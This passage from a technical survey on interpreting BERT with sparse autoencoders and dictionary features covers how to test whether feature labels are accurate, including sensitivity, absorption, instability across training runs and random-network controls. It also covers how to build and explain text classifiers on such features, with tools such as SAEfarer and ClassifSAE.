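Anand and colleagues assigned a group of styles to each sense, then removed one sense at a time and measured how much closer the sentences in a style moved to the centre of the opposite style. They assigned humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensive language to sense 2 (numbering starts at 0). Removing it reduced the distance for these four styles by 40% on average and hardly affected the other styles. Removing sense 7, to which they assigned determiners and certainty, reduced the distance by only 7%.

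Their probing scores suggest more overlap between the senses. All eight score between 0.92 and 0.94 for emoji use, so each contains nearly the same information about it. The paper assigns all-lower-case text to sense 3, but sense 3 has the second-lowest score for it (0.84), while senses 6 and 7 both score 0.98. Removing sense 7 also cut the distance for lower-case text by 70%. Metaphor fits its assigned sense better, since sense 2 scores 0.82 for it and no other sense scores above 0.77.

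A user who removes one sense to make a classifier ignore emojis would therefore leave much of the emoji information in place. iBERT is worth considering for a new system if clean style examples are available and eight broad blocks are detailed enough. Sparse coding is better for finding narrower features or explaining a BERT model already in use.

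## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

Researchers usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most. In BERT, this can produce labels that are clear but wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the texts that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious pattern, but that the pattern changed when the texts came from a different dataset.

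### A different pattern in each data set

Their main example is neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT-base. The sentences that activated it most in any one of three sources would have supported a confident label, but each source would have suggested a different one. The questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The passages from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. The sentences from novels were about people taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

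Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora, two samples of Wikipedia and a corpus of novels. They ran each sentence through BERT-base without fine-tuning and saved the final hidden state of the CLS token. A neuron here is one of that vector's 768 coordinates. For randomly chosen neurons, the researchers took the ten sentences with the highest values in one source. They did the same for random directions, which mix all the coordinates, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators read each set without knowing how the researchers had chosen it, and looked for a property that at least three of the sentences shared:

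| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest values on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although nobody had reason to think those directions stood for anything. So a clear pattern in the top ten is weak evidence that a direction is special.

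Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources, but this average may come from only a few neurons. The counts for the separate sources add up to 25, so the paper seems to count sets of sentences rather than neurons.

Part of the explanation is that sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region for each source and have different subjects.

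Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the fact that a neuron's top sentences show a pattern at all to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours. They measured how closely the distances among a neuron's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, so neighbourhoods may account for only some of the patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, which suggests that some patterns also came from the annotators' own interpretations.

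A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared there for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained after the researchers left these sentences out.

Some of BERT's directions do have a stable relation to the text. The researchers sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and counted 915 common words in each band. Within a single source, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of all pairs of a neuron and a word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This was true in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once. A stable relation to a word is not enough to label a neuron, however, because many neurons can have one with the same word. The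 frequency of "can" changed steadily along 120 neurons, and it would make little sense to call each of them the "can" neuron.

### Whether sparse features have the same problem

The experiment covered only neurons and random directions, so it doesn't show how often the features of a sparse dictionary would change their apparent meaning. A neuron has a value for every sentence, so sorting the sentences always gives a top ten, even in a source that contains nothing relevant. Sparse features have an advantage here because they are zero on most tokens. If a feature for song titles is never active in a collection of contracts, nobody will label it after contracts. TopK encoders have less of this advantage because they must activate k features on every token, so on unfamiliar text they will activate the features that fit best even if none fits well.

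In other respects, sparse features are just as easy to misread, because BERT still places similar texts close together and readers still tend to find patterns. The feature that Yun and colleagues labelled "consecutive adjectives" was probably misread in this way, since its activations fit the language of reviews at least as well as they fit that label. If its strongest examples in news reports and technical manuals were also strings of adjectives, the label would be much more credible. This check requires several collections of text and a set of random directions for comparison, but no new training.

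### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose that a feature has the label "disappointed expectations" and someone uses it to explain decisions about film reviews. The label could support three claims:

- The feature has this meaning. It is active when a reviewer expected more from the film, and inactive otherwise.
- The feature predicts the class. Reviews that activate it are more often negative, including reviews that played no part in choosing it.
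- The model uses the feature. If a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment calls a review negative, this direction in its hidden states contributed to the decision.

Any of these can be true without the others. A feature that responds to the name of an unpopular director could predict negative reviews well, but the label "negative sentiment" would still be wrong. In amnesic probing, a probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction, so a probe can detect information that the model doesn't need for that task.

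Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a different test for each kind of claim about a feature. To support a claim about its meaning, researchers need texts that could prove the label wrong. To support a claim about prediction, they should compare the feature with a probe trained on the original hidden states with the same labels. To support a claim about the model's computation, they have to intervene in the model.

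A new classifier that takes sparse features as its input uses them by construction, so the accuracy of its explanations depends mainly on whether the labels are right. Someone who wants to explain an existing BERT classifier also has to show that the classifier uses the features.

The common tests are listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
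| Reading the strongest examples | Whether they share a property | Weaker activations and other sources of text |
| Predicting activation on unseen texts | Whether the label separates active from inactive texts | Rare texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature |
| Sensitivity | Whether new texts like the examples activate the feature | Kinds of text that are missing from the examples |
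| Intervention | Whether changing the feature changes the output | Whether the label describes the right inputs |

Intervening on a feature gives the strongest evidence about whether a model uses it, but cannot replace the other tests. Changing the director feature could alter a model's decisions, and the label "disappointed expectations" would still be wrong.

### Predicting activation from a label

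A useful label should let a reader predict which unseen texts activate the feature. The most informative texts are hard negatives, which resemble the label but should not activate the feature. For a feature labelled "late delivery", these might include "the parcel came a day early" and "my train was late". The feature probably stands for parcels if the first text activates it, or for lateness in general if the second does.

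Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, researchers often give this work to language models. Bills and colleagues introduced the standard procedure for neurons, called simulation scoring, in 2023. One model writes a description of a neuron from its strongest examples, a second model uses the description to predict the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of compute, so many studies now use two tasks that need less, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024. In detection, the judging model identifies which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

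These scores measure how well a description separates active from inactive texts. They can be high for a feature that misses most of the texts its label describes. Imagine 10,000 customer reviews, of which people have marked 200 as complaints about late delivery:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about late delivery | 57 | 143 | 200 |
| Any other review | 3 | 9,797 | 9,800 |
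| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The feature's precision is 57/60 = 95%, so almost every review that activates it fits the label. Its recall is only 57/200 = 28.5%. The F1 score is 0.44.

Suppose a detection test draws 50 active and 50 inactive reviews at random. On average, 2.5 of the active reviews will not fit the label, and 0.7 of the inactive ones will. A judge who applies the label perfectly will therefore be right about 97 times out of 100, although the feature misses 143 of the 200 complaints. The misses barely lower the judge's score because they are rare among the inactive reviews. To find them, a researcher has to start from texts that fit the label and check how many activate the feature.

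Yun and colleagues measured recall for their BERT feature for the verb "left", and it was high. But the feature's label was "leaving, exiting", and the test did not cover "departed" or "went away". Recall depends on the label as well as the feature, so the same feature can have high recall for "the verb 'left'" and low recall for "leaving".

### Sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missing activations without writing a label at all. They tested SAEs trained on two generative language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Their procedure has three steps:

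1. Search 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest.
2. Show these passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and ask it for ten new texts with the same property.
3. Count how many of the new texts activate the feature. This share is its sensitivity.

From an SAE with about a million features, Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and still active on shortened passages. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among those high-scoring features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with 0.2 or less. So poor sensitivity affects a minority of the features that look interpretable, but it could not have been detected from their interpretability scores.

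Some texts might have failed to activate a feature because the language model wrote bad examples. To check this, annotators who did not know which texts had failed compared 62 of the failures with passages that did activate the feature. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real passages, compared with 83% of the real passages used as a control, and called only one failure unrelated.

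Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. This is a reason not to choose the largest dictionary that fits into memory. The selection left out 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, probably including many that are rare or need a long context, so the true averages could be lower or higher.

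High sensitivity does not guarantee high recall for a label. If the 57 complaints in the delivery example are all about parcels, the new texts will be about parcels too, and the feature may be active on all of them but still miss complaints about late furniture or groceries. Narrowing the label to "late parcels" would solve this. But if the feature is active on some complaints about parcels and inactive on others just like them, rewording the label will not help.

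### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary learning can leave gaps in what a feature covers. As a dictionary grows, a "mathematics" feature may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a worse case, absorption, in which the broad feature looks intact but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead.

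They tested this in generative models by looking for features that represent a word's first letter, since the right answer is always known. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for forms of "short" was active instead.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what the model encodes about "short". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the hidden state for "short" is s + w. The dictionary can reconstruct it in two ways:

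| | Features active on "short" | Activations | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s and w | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (s + w)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption needs only one active feature and so has a lower penalty. TopK has no penalty, but it also favors absorption, because absorption frees one of the k places for another feature. The broad feature stays inactive on "short" if its encoder direction is s − w, because the dot product of s − w with s + w is zero. The dot product of s − w with s alone is 1, so the feature is still active on other words that start with S.

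Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial data set with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the broader feature's direction into its latent for the narrower one. Its latent for the broader feature then failed to fire when the narrower feature was present.

An experiment on the "short" feature shows that the model uses the absorbed information. The feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction of a linear probe, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name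 the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and smaller numbers for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more frequent in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. Features tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and high recall but low precision in those with many, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

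These results all come from generative models. A hierarchy of concepts combined with pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Both are present when training an SAE on BERT, so absorption probably occurs there too, though the rates may differ.

Splitting does less harm than absorption. One SAE had separate features for words starting with capital L and lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues point out that both are easy to identify, and that for some purposes two narrow features are more useful than a broad one. A classifier can compensate for absorption by giving weight to the broad feature and to every feature that has absorbed part of it, but its explanations then become misleading. If a task depended on first letters, an explanation could list the feature for "short" when the classifier had used it only to detect the initial S.

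Several newer designs are meant to represent hierarchies directly. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. They may reduce absorption, but Tian and colleagues found that their sensitivity also falls as they grow.

### Different runs and different features

A label may describe its feature well even though the feature depends on the SAE's random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in that initialization. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They saw the same effect in several layers of three generative models. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

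SPINE was similarly unstable on static embeddings, although its similarity scores hardly varied. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the space rather than as the list of features the model actually uses. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a label. A feature that appears in only one run can be correctly labeled as active on late deliveries, but we would have to find it in at least one more run before claiming that BERT has a feature for late deliveries.

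Repeated training cannot establish what a feature means, because the same mistake can recur in every run. Artificial data allow a more direct test, since the true features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 such features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody can choose k this way for BERT, because the true features of its hidden states are unknown.

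### Labels for an untrained network

Automatic scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia generative models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features and then judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

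Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. The random models evidently preserve something about the text that a description can capture, and this control removes it.

The likeliest candidate is the identity of the tokens. A random network still gives similar vectors to different occurrences of "bank", so an SAE can learn a feature for "bank", and the description will be accurate. A simple calculation shows why random weights need not destroy such structure. If the input to a layer is x = Dz + ε, with sparse activations z and noise ε, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

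Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The dictionary changes from D to WD, but the sparse activations stay the same. Transformers also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues offer only small simulations for these steps and leave the full explanation open.

They did find a measure that separated the models. For each feature, they calculated how its total activation was distributed over different tokens in its strongest examples:

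H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share that falls on token t. A feature active only on "bank" has H = 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, the average rose with depth, so later layers had more features that did not depend on a single token. In the random models it stayed low.

Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may find much more in trained models than in random ones, but that the average score does not show it. In earlier work on one-layer transformers, however, the score did separate trained from random models, and the gap was also wider in the smallest Pythia models. With chess games as data, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

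For BERT, the same control would mean training an SAE on a copy with random weights and scoring both sets of labels. The comparison matters most for lexical features, which made up about a third of those that Clavié and colleagues sorted. Token identity cannot explain how the feature for the verb "left" separates the verb from other uses of the word, but only a random network could show how much of that separation depends on training.

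### Changing a feature without changing the rest

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change its activation and run the remaining layers. The simplest method is to encode the hidden state h, change the activations from z to z′, and pass on the new reconstruction b + Dz′. This makes two changes at once. An SAE never reconstructs h perfectly, so

h = b + Dz + e,

where the error e is whatever the active features leave out. Replacing h with b + Dz′ changes the feature and also deletes e. If the output changes, either could be the cause.

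The remedy is to add the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e.

Since e = h − b − Dz, this becomes

h′ = b + Dz′ + h − b − Dz = h + D(z′ − z).

The reconstruction cancels out, so only the intended change remains. To switch off feature i with direction dᵢ, one subtracts only zᵢdᵢ from the hidden state.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows how much this can matter. There, h = (1.2, 1.6), the ReLU encoder's reconstruction was (0.8, 1.4), and feature 1, with the direction (1, 0), had an activation of 0.2. Suppose that the rest of the model simply adds the two coordinates, and that we want to know the effect of feature 1:

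| What the model receives | Vector | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hidden state | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | – |
| Feature 1 removed, error kept | (1.0, 1.6) | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Reconstruction with nothing removed | (0.8, 1.4) | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Reconstruction with feature 1 removed | (0.6, 1.4) | 2.0 | −0.8 |

Comparing the last row with the first would give feature 1 an effect of 0.8, four times its real size. In this linear example, subtracting the third row's change from the fourth's would also give the right answer. In a real network the two changes can interact, so keeping the error is safer.

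The damage from reconstruction also varies by layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure it as the change in a model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the original hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, reconstructions were more accurate in later layers, and subsequent layers amplified the remaining errors less. GPT-2 Small differed much less between layers. Replacing Llama's hidden states with reconstructions could therefore make a feature in an early layer look more important than one in a late layer only because the early layer's reconstruction was worse.

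Even a clean edit needs a control, as amnesic probing did. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected features from two generative models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose directions should promote a group of related words according to the model's weights. They removed each feature on the text that activated it most and measured how the score of its most closely associated word changed. As a control, they made a change of the same size by removing another feature that was active on the same token but not associated with a coherent group of words.

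Removing the selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. This is good evidence that these directions affect the words that the weights suggest. But the test used the text on which each feature was strongest, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations. It also measured the feature's effect on output, so it did not check a label based on the texts that activate the feature.

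A null result is harder to interpret. A model may encode the same information in several places, so that removing one feature has no effect even though the model normally uses it. Absorption also produces false negatives. Removing the "starts with S" feature has no effect on "short" because the feature was already inactive there.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with a hidden state that has two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers don't use it. The second coordinate controls the output but is zero for every ordinary review. A positive review then has the hidden state (1, 0) and a negative one has (−1, 0).

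Suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The positive review has a value of 1/√2 along it and the negative one has −1/√2, so the direction predicts sentiment perfectly. To give the positive review the negative one's value, the researcher subtracts (1, 1), producing (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, which changes the output. The direction predicts the class and controls the output, yet the model never uses it on ordinary text, where the second coordinate is always zero.

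Keeping the reconstruction error does not prevent this, because the model would never produce the edited vector by itself. A better test replaces the feature's activation with values that occur in real texts and checks whether the edited hidden states still resemble natural ones. It also traces the effect through the later layers to see whether ordinary positive and negative reviews differ along the same path.

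## What an interpretable classifier built on these features needs

Sparse features can make text classification interpretable by explaining an existing BERT classifier or by serving as the only input to a new one. Both approaches list named features beside each decision, but only the second computes the decision entirely from such features.

### Explaining a classifier or replacing it

Suppose a news agency uses a fine-tuned BERT to sort articles by topic. Training a dictionary on the model's hidden states doesn't change the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. But the classifier still uses the full hidden states, so an explanation based on the dictionary's features is only a hypothesis about how it works, and can miss whatever determined a particular article's classification.

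If the agency trains a new classifier on the features instead, each decision depends only on those features. But the new classifier will probably sort some articles differently from the old one, so explaining its decisions doesn't explain the old one's. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that a useful classifier built on sparse features doesn't necessarily show what the original model computed.

Neither approach explains how BERT arrived at the features. A new classifier can show that a "share prices" feature was active on "jumped", but BERT computed that activation from the words through up to 12 layers of attention, with no named steps in between.

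Either way, the explanations need five things:

- Tested feature labels, because a wrong label gives a wrong reason even when the arithmetic behind it is right.
- A simple final classifier with few non-zero weights, because a person has to be able to read all the reasons for a decision.
- A pooling rule that keeps the link to the words, because a reader can only check "share prices" by looking at the passage that activated it.
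- An account of what the features leave out, because the missing part can decide the class.
- A reader who can check and correct the result, because an explanation prevents no mistakes if nobody can act on it.

The classifier needs sparse weights even when the feature activations are sparse. With 6,144 features and four classes, a linear classifier has 24,576 weights. An article of 40 tokens with 8 active features per token can activate up to 320 different features, and each of them could affect the decision. If only 50 features have non-zero weights for a class, the list of those features is short enough to read. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) applied sparse final layers to BERT's own deep features to classify sentiment and toxic comments. But a sparse classifier may keep one of two near-duplicate features and drop the other, so a feature with zero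 weight may still be relevant to the class.

### How a score splits into features

The cleanest case is a linear classifier that works directly on a hidden state h. Its score is w·h, where w is the vector of weights. Replacing h with b + Dz + e and multiplying out gives

w·h = w·b + Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j. The term w·b is the same for every text and can include the classifier's own constant. Each feature contributes its activation zⱼ multiplied by w·dⱼ, the effect of one unit of that feature on the score. The last term is the effect of everything the active features fail to reproduce.

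With several classes, each has its own weights. To explain why the classifier labelled an article Business rather than Sci/Tech, one sets w to the Business weights minus the Sci/Tech weights. A positive score then favours Business.

Here are invented numbers for two articles about a chipmaker. Article A is mainly about a jump in the company's shares, and article B is mainly about its new processor:

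| Term | Effect per unit | Article A: activation | Article A: contribution | Article B: activation | Article B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, w·b | – | – | −0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| Share prices | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| New technology | −0.6 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Company names | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Total without the error | | | 0.4 | | −0.3 |
| Error, w·e | – | – | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |
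| Score | | | 0.5 | | 0.2 |

The classifier assigns both articles to Business. For article A, the named features alone also give Business. For article B, they add up to −0.3, which alone would give Sci/Tech, but the error term reverses the decision. An explanation of article B that listed only the features would therefore support Sci/Tech, even though the classifier chose Business.

A small reconstruction error e can still shift the classifier's score. If a hidden state has length 10 and the error makes up 4% of its squared length, the error has length 2. With a weight vector w of length 1, it can shift the score by between −2 and 2. Ordinary dictionary training makes the error small but does not control whether it points along w. An explanation should therefore show w·e beside the features, and developers should count how often removing w·e from the score changes the predicted class.

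A new classifier trained on the features has the score c + Σⱼ vⱼzⱼ, with its own constant c and weights vⱼ. The score has no error term because e is not an input, so the classifier would have to classify article B without the information that added 0.5. Information missing from the features can therefore lower the classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't make the explanations incomplete.

The contributions add up to the score, not to a probability. If the classifier is a logistic regression, a score of 0.5 means a 62% probability of Business over Sci/Tech, and a score of 0.2 means 55%. The contribution of 1.5 from share prices multiplies the odds of Business by about 4.5, but the number of percentage points it adds depends on the other contributions.

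### Why a nonlinear head breaks the sum

Suppose two features contribute p and q to a hidden unit whose output is max(0, p + q − 1). If both contributions are 1, the output is 1. Removing either feature reduces it to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. One could give each feature half the credit, but that is a convention and can't be read from the weights. The effect of a feature depends on which others are active.

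The same problem arises when the dictionary describes an earlier layer. A feature at layer 8 passes through four more layers, each with attention and other nonlinear steps, before it reaches the output. Even after BERT's final layer, the usual implementation passes the CLS vector through another small layer with a nonlinear function (tanh) before applying the class weights. The exact sum applies only after that function. One can explain such a classifier by training the dictionary on the vector after the tanh, or by intervening on earlier features and measuring the effects. A new classifier avoids the problem if it is linear in the features.

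### From tokens to a whole text

A classifier needs one vector per text, but the dictionary gives every token its own activations. The pooling rule decides how much length and repetition matter. These are the pooled values of an invented "share prices" feature in three articles:

| Article | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, one with an activation of 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 tokens, one with an activation of 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
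| 40 tokens, ten with an activation of 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 40 |

The mean makes a single mention count for less in a long article, the sum favours long articles with many mentions, and the maximum ignores both length and repetition. The maximum suits topics that one phrase can identify, but a single false activation has as much influence as ten correct ones.

Averaging preserves the decomposition. If h̄, z̄ and ē are averages over the n tokens of a text, then

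h̄ = b + Dz̄ + ē,

so the score of a classifier that averages hidden states splits exactly, and feature j on token i contributes zᵢⱼ(w·dⱼ)/n. With maximum pooling, a new linear classifier still has an exact sum, and each feature's contribution can be traced to the token where it was strongest. But the vector of maxima does not reconstruct any hidden state that the original BERT classifier used, so it can't provide an exact explanation of that classifier.

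The order of averaging and encoding also matters. If a developer averages the hidden states before applying a TopK or ReLU encoder, the features describe the average, and there is no definite way to divide them among the tokens. A dictionary trained only on the CLS token has a similar drawback, since its features describe the whole text and tracing them to words requires another method.

Even with token-level features, the highlighted word only marks where the feature was active. The cause may be several words away, because BERT computes each token's hidden state from the whole text. A useful display shows the highlighted word in its full context and lets the reader change the text to see whether the activation disappears.

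### SAEfarer, a tool for exploring a news classifier

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer, a tool for exploring existing classifiers. Their main example is a BERT-base model that sorts AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained a TopK SAE on the hidden states of one layer, expanding 768 coordinates to 6,144 features, with 8 active per token.

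A person can't realistically read all 6,144 features, so SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the model's predictions and mistakes. It treats a feature as active in an article if at least one token activates it. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix, which counts articles by predicted and true class. To investigate one kind of mistake, a user can select Business as the predicted class and Sci/Tech as the true class. If 200 articles activate a feature and 30 of them fit that selection, the feature scores 15%. The user can also rank features by the model's error rate on the articles that activate them, or by how often the model assigns those articles to a given class.

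Ranking by these percentages can put very rare features at the top. A feature that is active in only two articles, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% and ranks above one that is active in hundreds of misclassified articles. Users therefore also need the activation rate, which SAEfarer displays in the same table.

For a single feature, SAEfarer shows short snippets around the tokens with the highest activations, the confusion matrix, and a chart of the model's average class probabilities at different activation levels. If several tokens in an article activate the feature, the chart uses the highest activation. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues found features for sports statistics, hostages, two Nintendo consoles, and emotions about finance. Other features were hard to interpret or seemed spurious.

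Weak activations often had a different meaning from strong ones. One feature's strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, but weaker ones were about international conflict in general. Another feature was strongest on mentions of the Space Shuttle but also weakly active on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. This affects the rankings, because SAEfarer counts every activation equally, however weak, and it would also affect a classifier that gave that feature a large weight under the label "Space Shuttle".

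Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students who researched interpretability and already knew SAEs. Each session lasted two hours, including a tutorial, practice on another model and 30 minutes of free exploration of the news classifier. On a standard usability questionnaire, the students rated the tool 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100. The average of 79 corresponds to "good".

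The students found the rankings helpful but often wanted more context than the snippets gave. For some features with high error rates, the model's predictions looked reasonable, and without the whole article the students could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. When someone copied a snippet into the test box, the activations could differ from those in the original article because the surrounding words were missing. Most students also wanted to see all the features active in one text. SAEfarer presents features one at a time, so it can't show how they combine in a single decision.

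Some students doubted the quality of the features. One called SAEfarer a nice tool but expected it to "be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other dictionary sizes and newer SAE designs, and ignoring the padding tokens that bring texts to the same length.

The trial shows that specialists can use the tool, but it did not measure whether they reached correct conclusions about the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues also acknowledge that their rankings measure correlation, not causation. In a BERT classifier, the standard output layer receives only the CLS vector, so a final-layer feature on any other token cannot affect the decision, even if it is active only in Sports articles. Features on those tokens at earlier layers can affect the decision, but only an intervention would show whether they do.

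### Extracting the concepts that change decisions

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) tested this by intervention in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. Their method, ClassifSAE, searches for a small set of features that account for a trained model's decisions. For BERT, they trained a TopK SAE on the final CLS vectors of the classification data, with 10 active features per text and twice as many features as the vectors have coordinates.

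ClassifSAE adds two terms to the usual reconstruction loss:

- A linear classifier has to reproduce the model's own predictions from a small subset of the features. This pushes information about the decision into that subset, while the remaining features help with reconstruction.
- A penalty discourages features that are active too often. In a batch of 500 texts with a limit of 10%, a feature can be active on 50 texts without cost, and its activations on any others add to the loss. SPINE limited the average activity of its units for a similar reason.

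The prediction term has a weight of 1, and the other two terms have weights of 0.01. The classification task therefore shapes the features from the start, so they aren't a task-independent list of what BERT represents.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with ICA, an ordinary TopK SAE, and two methods called ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. All searched for 20 concepts in seven language models on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They used these measures:

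- Recovery accuracy is the share of texts that keep their predicted class when the reconstruction from the concepts replaces the original hidden state.
- The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the researchers remove one concept. They count only texts that activate the concept. If a concept is active in 5% of texts and decides half of them, its flip rate is 50%, although it affects only 2.5% of all texts.
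- Coherence is the average similarity between the texts that activate a concept, according to a separate sentence encoder. The table gives it in standard deviations above the average for all pairs of texts.

These are the results for BERT, averaged over the four tasks:

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | Coherence | Share of texts activating a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
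| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |

ClassifSAE produced the most coherent concepts, but HI-Concept's concepts changed decisions three times as often. HI-Concept's training directly rewards influence on decisions, so this lead is expected. HI-Concept took about 11 minutes to train for BERT on the news data, compared with two and a half for ClassifSAE.

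Recovery accuracy measures how often omitting part of the hidden state changes the predicted class. For ClassifSAE on BERT, the prediction changed for 2.3% of texts when only the concepts remained. In tweet sentiment classification, it changed for 5.8% of tweets. For those tweets, a list of concepts would explain a different class from the one the model originally predicted.

The coherence scores need more caution. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE scored highest for every combination of model and task, but their detailed results include exceptions. On film reviews with BERT, ClassifSAE's raw similarity was 0.305, against 0.310 for the TopK SAE and 0.307 for HI-Concept. All the methods scored similarly on this task, perhaps because any two film reviews resemble each other. The measure also gives higher scores to texts that share a topic, so a concept such as disappointed expectations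 could be clear and still score poorly if the disappointed reviewers wrote about very different films.

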